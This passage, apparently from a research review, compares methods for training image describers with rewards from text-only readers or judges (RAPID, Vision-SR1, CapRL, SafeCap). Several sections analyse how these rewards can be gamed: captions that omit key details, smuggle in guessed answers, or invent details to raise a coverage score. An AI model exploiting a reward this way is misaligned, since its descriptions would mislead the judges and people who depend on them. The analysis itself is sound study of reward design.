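The choice of reader during training affected what the describer wrote. With R1-Distilled-7B, captions averaged about 654 tokens and the final score was 53.2. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, captions averaged 153 tokens and the score was 51.3. Gou and colleagues suggest that a strong reader can succeed with a brief caption, so training with one rewards captions that leave details out. A weaker reader led to overlong captions that included wrong solutions, and a score of 51.9. Caption training also helped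 with readers that weren't used in training, so the describer hadn't simply adapted to one model.

Larger describers also help, though the gains level off. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* found that a text-only reader correctly answered 66.1% of the questions RAPID used for training when the captions came from a 3-billion-parameter model, 70.4% when they came from a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 75% when they came from a model with 32 or 72 billion parameters.

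### Vision-SR1 and a model that reads its own description

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as describer, reader and policy. The model first receives an image and a question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again. The description gets a reward of 1 if this second answer is correct. The first answer has its own reward, and the training method keeps the two rewards separate so that a good description isn't penalized when the reasoning after it is wrong.

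No second model is needed, so the overhead is modest. In one comparison, 20 training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5, or 24% longer, although the paper also reports an overhead of 10–15%.

Li and colleagues consider a description faithful if it leads to the correct answer, but an inaccurate description can do that too. The model reads the question before it writes the description, so it can include an answer it has already guessed, and this reward, unlike RAPID's, does not penalize that. The model may also understand its own vague wording better than another reader would, which matters if the description is meant for a separate judge.

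### When the reader doesn't need the description

A reader can also answer correctly from prior knowledge instead of the caption. If the question is what colour a ripe banana is, the reader will probably be right whatever the caption says. This does little harm if the reader is right every time, because all the captions then earn the same reward and the question gives GRPO no training signal. It does more harm if the reader is right only some of the time, because a lucky guess can give a poor caption a higher reward than a good one.

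CapRL's filter removes most of these questions. Training on 20,000 examples the filter had rejected, instead of 20,000 it had kept, lowered the average by 1.1 points. CapRL also shuffles the answer options and queries the reader eight times per caption, which reduces the effect of luck and of the reader's bias toward certain option positions. With one query per caption, the average fell from 48.3 to 47.3.

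Gou and colleagues measured how well their readers did with no information about the image, but only as a baseline in a preliminary test. Neither their reward nor the one in Vision-SR1 corrects for what a reader can answer without that information, although Li and colleagues report that Vision-SR1's training reduced the model's overall reliance on such shortcuts.

### SafeCap rewards agreement about risk

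Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, use captions to help a model recognise dangerous requests, including ones where the danger is visible only in the image. The policy writes a caption and then an answer. A frozen text-only model receives the caption and the user's question, and writes its own answer. A judge then decides whether the two answers agree about the risk, and separately rates how much the caption covers, without seeing the image:

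caption reward = agreement (0 or 1) × coverage (0 to 5)

The agreement score is 1 if both answers recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither gives unsafe advice. The reward therefore measures consistency and apparent detail, not whether the caption is true. Suppose a user asks what is in a jar labelled "bleach", and the caption describes the jar but omits the label, which is the most important detail. If both answers are "a clear liquid", they agree, and the caption is still rewarded. Invented details about the table or the room could raise the reward further. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage score doesn't measure factual correctness.

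Prior knowledge matters here too. If the question alone reveals the danger, the text-only model can recognise it whatever the caption contains.

A separate reward for the policy's answer is u × γ^h, where u is the answer's usefulness and h is its risk, both rated from 0 to 5, and γ is between 0 and 1. A useful but risky answer therefore gets a low reward.

Training raised four models' average scores on five safety benchmarks by 3.7 to 19.0 points, compared with the same models writing a caption first without training. For two of the models, adding the caption had lowered the safety average by 9.2 and 6.6 points, so part of their improvement may only make up for that loss.

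The captions were less dependable on their own. Before training, a text-only model that read Qwen3.5-4B's captions averaged 46.6 on six tests of visual ability, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 56.4 with the images. Ma and colleagues report that training's effect on results from captions alone varied more between models than its effect on the policy's own answers.

### From answering questions to judging answers

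These results measure how well models answer questions or handle risky requests, so we can only infer that a trained describer would help a text-only reward model rank answers more accurately. Better coverage should leave the judge with fewer claims that it can't check, but the lower precision on video could cancel some of that benefit. Repeating the Cascade experiment with the same reward model and answers, changing only the describer, would test this directly.

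The judge could also question the describer after reading an answer. The readers in all four systems answer questions but never ask them. For the answer "Four crates of apples at 3.50, and a cat under the table", the judge could ask how many crates there are, what the sign reads and what animal is under the table. Open questions would be safer than "Is there a cat under the table?", because vision-language models tend to accept what a question assumes. However, the describer would have to process the image again for each question, which would offset much of the computation saved by using a text-only judge.
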